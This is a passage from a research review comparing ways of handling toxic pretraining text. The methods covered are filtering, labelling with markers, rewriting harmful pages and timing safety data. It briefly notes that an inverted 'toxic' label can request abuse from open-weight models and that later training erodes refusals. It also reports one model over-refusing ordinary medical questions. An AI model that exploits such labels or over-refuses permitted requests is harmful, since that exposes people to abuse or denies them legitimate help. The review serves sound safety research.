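The 4chan model was the more toxic of the two before treatment but the less toxic after every treatment. Weak steering gives the most convincing comparison, because the 4chan model's ToxiGen score was less than half the other model's at nearly the same loss. DPO also worked much better on the 4chan model. Supervised fine-tuning made a difference of only about two points, so the benefit depends heavily on the kind of post-training.

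The results for stronger steering overstate the 4chan model's advantage, because strong steering also damaged that model more. It raised the 4chan model's perplexity from about 14 to 25, and the clean model's only from 13 to 18. It is fairer to compare medium steering of the 4chan model with strong steering of the clean model, since these led to similar losses (2.85 and 2.88). In that comparison, the 4chan model did much better on ToxiGen (8.2 against 19.8) but slightly worse on RealToxicityPrompts (14.3 against 13.3).

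The proposed mechanism has less support than the practical result, and these losses also fit it badly. If toxicity were less entangled in the 4chan model, steering against it should have done less harm to everything else, yet medium and strong steering did about twice as much. The same steering setting may push the 4chan model further, which would explain why its toxicity also fell more.

### How far the 4chan result reaches

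Adding 4chan data helped only up to a point. With steering, toxicity fell as the 4chan share rose to 10%, then increased at higher shares, though it stayed below the clean model's. After DPO, the best share was 10% on one test and 15% on the other. Li and colleagues chose the 10% model after seeing the steering results, which slightly biases the results in its favor. They advise developers to find the right amount for their own models by experiment.

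With 5% 4chan text, the ToxiGen score after DPO was 33.9, five points below the clean model's. Ten percent is far more than an ordinary crawl contains, since Mendu and colleagues found hate or violence on only 0.2% of Common Crawl pages. A developer who wanted 10% would have to seek out abusive text, because switching off a term list would not supply enough. The experiment is therefore better evidence about adding hateful text on purpose than about leaving web text unfiltered.

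4chan posts differ from C4 in style and subject as well as toxicity, and the experiment had no control with harmless forum posts. In the SLUNG experiments, harmless Reddit sentences did not help a model recognise abuse, so toxicity itself probably matters here too. But those experiments did not test how easily a model can be detoxified.

Perspective produced all the toxicity scores, although Welbl and colleagues had found it unreliable on heavily detoxified models. ToxiGen's statements are about social groups, so a steered model could also lower its score by changing the subject. Only human readers could tell this apart from writing about the group decently.

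The size of the model and its training set may matter most. If 0.3% of a 10-trillion-token training set were hateful and violent text, the share Mendu and colleagues found in C4, the model would still see about 30 billion tokens of it, more than the whole training set in any of these experiments. The model would therefore be familiar with toxic text despite its small share of the data, and a larger model has more dimensions in which to store it. Li and colleagues say that they give a "definitive answer" on whether to filter toxic text. That claim is much too strong for results from one small model and one forum, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiment at a larger scale.

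Work on other subjects suggests that the filtering method affects later safety training. When Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions, the model whose corpus had been filtered by removing whole medical documents refused ordinary requests nearly as often as medical ones, unlike the models trained with token filtering. C4's rule also deletes whole documents, so the document-filtering result is more relevant to term lists, although toxicity may behave differently from medicine.

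### Keeping toxic text but labelling it

A developer can also keep the toxic text and label it, as Google did for part of PaLM 2's training data. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, tested this as conditional training. They scored every sentence with Detoxify, an open toxicity classifier, and put a "good" or "bad" marker in front of it. Otherwise the training was ordinary. If 5% of sentences are bad, a normal model learns the mixture

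p(text) = 0.95 × p(text | good) + 0.05 × p(text | bad)

whereas the conditional model learns the two parts separately. Anyone who wants harmless text starts the model off with the "good" marker, which drops the second part.

The models had 124 million parameters and trained on 3.3 billion tokens from the Pile. The average toxicity score of their unprompted output was 0.0141 after ordinary training and 0.0011 after conditional training, a fall of 92%. Filtering was one of the strongest alternatives, but the filtered model was worse than the ordinary one at predicting the last word of a passage, while the conditional model was slightly better. Detoxify both labelled the training text and scored the output, so the experiment would not have revealed Detoxify's mistakes.

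Korbak and colleagues also tested whether the markers could be added after pretraining instead. They trained models without markers on the first 50% or 90% of the tokens, then introduced them for the rest. Both versions were clearly more toxic than the model trained with markers from the start, even though 10% of the training budget is far more than developers usually use for fine-tuning. This is some of the best evidence for acting during pretraining, but the models were small. The reply was "We're not sure" when a reader asked in a LessWrong discussion of the paper whether the result would hold for models with billions of parameters.

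In *Adding Instructions during Pretraining* (2023), Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues at Nvidia tested two kinds of label on models with up to 8.3 billion parameters. They cut the corpus into pieces of 2,000 tokens, scored each piece with Perspective, and labelled only the clear cases.

| Method | Label for scores below 0.1 | Label for scores of 0.5 or more |
|---|---|---|
| MEDA | "toxicity: 0.1" | "toxicity: 0.5" |
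| INST | For example, "This is a non-toxic post. Post:" | For example, "This is a toxic post. Post:" |

They left some of the clear cases unlabelled so that the model would also see such text in its natural form. With INST, about 65% of the corpus had no label. For comparison, they trained models on a filtered corpus in which they had replaced every piece that scored 0.5 or more with harmless text.

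INST lowered the chance of a toxic continuation on RealToxicityPrompts by 61%, MEDA by 54% and filtering by 17%, averaged over four sets of models with 357 million or 1.3 billion parameters. At 8.3 billion parameters, INST lowered it by 69.5% and filtering by 19.6%, so INST's advantage over filtering did not shrink at the larger size.

Nearly all of this reduction depends on putting the "non-toxic" label in front of the prompt. Without the label, INST's reduction was 54 points smaller, at about 7%, which is less than filtering achieved. Prabhumoye and colleagues also acknowledge that anyone can use the opposite label to ask for toxic text. For models with public weights, labelling therefore has the same weakness that Arnett and colleagues see in other safeguards outside the training data.

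The effect on recognising abuse is less clear. In tests where the model saw 32 labelled examples and then judged new posts, filtering improved the average AUC by 2.5%, and the two labelling methods improved it by 1.3% to 1.4%. This conflicts with the trade-off reported by Longpre and colleagues. In a separate run that removed the most toxic 2.5% of documents without replacing them, the same score fell by 8%. Removing so little text should not lower the score that much, so chance probably accounts for part of both results.

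The format of the labels matters. When the researchers replaced MEDA's two fixed values with Perspective's exact scores, such as "toxicity: 0.67", the reduction for their smallest model was only 7%, compared with 36% for ordinary MEDA. Li and colleagues compared MEDA and INST with their own method and report ToxiGen scores of 22.0 for MEDA and 19.0 for INST, both worse than the 16.3 of their weakly steered 4chan model. But they describe MEDA as using the exact scores, which is the weaker version. They also seem to have applied the labels to clean C4, which has very little toxic text to label. A fair test would label the mixture with 10% 4chan text.

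Researchers have tried related ideas at other stages of training. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) describes fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model on 24,000 toxic but persuasive Reddit replies, using a prompt that openly asked for a mean or harassing answer. Four of the five prompts tested led to less harassment later than the comparison method, presumably because the model had learned to be abusive on request rather than in general. *IF-GUIDE* (2025) describes a method that, without labels, estimates how much each piece of training text contributes to toxic output and suppresses that influence during training. It reduced toxicity more than several recent post-training methods.

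### Rewriting harmful pages

Rewriting keeps a page's subject and changes how the page treats it. The largest test is in *Safety Pretraining*, whose researchers trained models with 1.7 billion parameters. They rated web pages from 0 (safe) to 5 and then treated the unsafe ones in several ways:

- Llama 3.1 rewrote pages rated 1 to 3 so that they explained why the content was harmful.
- Pages rated 4 or 5 became dialogues in which somebody asks for something harmful and an assistant politely refuses.
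- A model turned those dialogues into short educational articles with a moral lesson.
- Harmful text received a warning marker at random positions, about one in 20. While writing, the model could then consider several continuations and drop the half most likely to lead to the marker.

All the models then went through the same fine-tuning, which included examples of refusals. Afterward, they complied with almost no harmful requests, whatever their pretraining data. The differences between them returned when the researchers trained them a little further on harmless school mathematics problems, so tests run only after the first fine-tuning would have missed the effect of the pretraining data.

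| Pretraining text | Harmful requests the model complied with after the mathematics training |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8% |
| Only pages rated 0 | 43.8% |
| Plus rewritten pages | 33.6% |
| Plus refusals | 25.1% |
| Plus moral lessons | 20.0% |
| Plus warning markers | about 8% |

Strict filtering alone made the model slightly worse than no filtering. The researchers suggest that a model that has never seen harmful text cannot learn how to respond to it, which is consistent with Li and colleagues. However, the gap is only five points, and the tests measure a different behaviour, which is whether a model will help with things like fraud or hacking. A model that refuses to help with these can still insult people.

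The later rows show large gains, but each one adds new text written to teach good behaviour, so they do not prove that the toxic originals were necessary. A developer might do as well by deleting every harmful page and adding refusals written from scratch, a combination the researchers did not try. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports a similar pattern for stories and discussion about AI systems that misbehave. Adding documents about well-behaved AI systems improved models more than filtering out the bad examples did. The paper still describes a role for filtering out especially harmful material.

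Markers worked much better when introduced in pretraining than afterwards. *Safety Pretraining* reports that, after the mathematics training, the model complied with about 30% of harmful requests if markers had been introduced only in fine-tuning, compared with about 8% if they had been introduced in pretraining. Korbak and colleagues had also found pretraining more effective, using much smaller models and a different measure, which makes the conclusion more credible.

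Rewriting can remove historical detail, as one published example shows. A web page showed a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, with a caption noting that such postcards were popular souvenirs. Llama 3.1 turned it into a conversation in which a child asks about the picture and a parent explains that lynching was a painful part of history. The caption documents a crime without promoting it, so Mendu and colleagues would call the page topical. The excerpt of the conversation printed in the paper leaves out the year, the town and the souvenirs. Deleting the page would have lost more, but a model learns history better from the original than from the rewrite.

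*Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) directly compares rewriting with deletion, using very small models and the BabyLM corpus, in which 3.39% of sentences were toxic or hateful. When a larger model rewrote these sentences, general performance improved slightly but social bias fell only a little, possibly because the larger model added its own biases. Deleting the sentences reduced bias much more but slightly reduced performance. The researchers also deleted an equal number of harmless sentences, a control that Longpre and colleagues lacked. Performance fell by the same amount, but bias did not fall nearly as far. In this case, filtering lowered performance because it left less text to train on, and it reduced bias because the text it removed was toxic. The researchers did not add post-training, so the reduction in bias might not last.

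A developer with a capable enough model could rewrite even the worst sources. *Generative Data Refinement* (2025) used Google's Gemini Pro 1.5 to rewrite 100,000 pairs of messages from 4chan, to try to keep the knowledge in them and remove the abuse. The rewritten text would presumably be of little use to Li and colleagues, who wanted their models to see the abuse.

### When to introduce the harmful material

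*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) is a later study by a team that includes five of the *Safety Pretraining* researchers. The team again trained models with 1.7 billion parameters, this time on 600 billion tokens. Each model began with safe pages only, and the team added the rewritten pages, refusals and markers after 0%, 20% or 60% of the training, or never.

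The model trained only on safe pages was the least safe straight after pretraining. With ordinary text generation, the safest models were those whose training introduced harmful material after 20% or 60% of pretraining. After fine-tuning and the extra mathematics training, introducing the harmful material at 20% gave the best results. When the researchers used the markers to steer the output, introducing it from the start worked best, probably because the model had longer to learn what the marker meant.

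Sam and colleagues suggest that a model may benefit from learning ordinary language before it learns about harm. Starting later also reduces the total amount of rewritten text, so timing and quantity changed together. They reasonably reply that more of this text did not consistently make models safer. But they appear to have pretrained only one model for each setting, so small differences between 20% and 60% are weak evidence.

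Introducing the rewritten pages early also seems to have preserved knowledge. On TriviaQA, a test of general facts, models scored 12.7% when the pages were introduced at the start of training, 10.0% when they were introduced 20% of the way through, and 5.8% at 60%. Models trained only on safe pages scored 6.0%. Most of the other tests changed much less. The pages that a safety filter removes evidently contain many facts, and rewriting them preserved enough of those facts to double the TriviaQA score.

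Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, made six copies of a one-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2 that had been trained on 49 billion tokens. They trained each copy on another 500 million tokens of a different kind of text: educational web pages, web pages chosen by a different quality filter, writing about values, mathematics, synthetic textbooks or safety text. The safety text contained harmful scenarios and unsafe answers together with criticism of them, and drew partly on RealToxicityPrompts. All six copies then went through the same fine-tuning and DPO.

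After fine-tuning, the copies refused harmful requests about equally often. DPO then lowered the refusal rate by 32.2 percentage points in the copy that had finished on educational web pages, but by only 24.0 points in the one that had finished on safety text. The differently filtered web pages gave little or no protection. That filter selects for quality rather than low toxicity, so the result is not evidence against toxicity filters. Like the *Safety Pretraining* results, it shows that two models can pass the same safety tests and still respond differently to the next round of training.

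The preference data came from UltraFeedback, a general collection of rated answers that Li and colleagues had also used for DPO. Training on it made models less toxic in their experiment but more likely to comply with harmful requests in this one. A model can avoid toxic language and still comply with harmful requests, so a low toxicity score after DPO does not guarantee safety in other respects.

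Lu and colleagues trained two more copies of the model on the same safety text and filtered web pages, in opposite orders. The protection appeared only when the safety text came last. It also depended on the amount of added text relative to earlier training. The 500 million tokens were about 1% of the model's earlier training data. When the researchers added the same amount to a model trained on about 4 trillion tokens, the effect almost disappeared.
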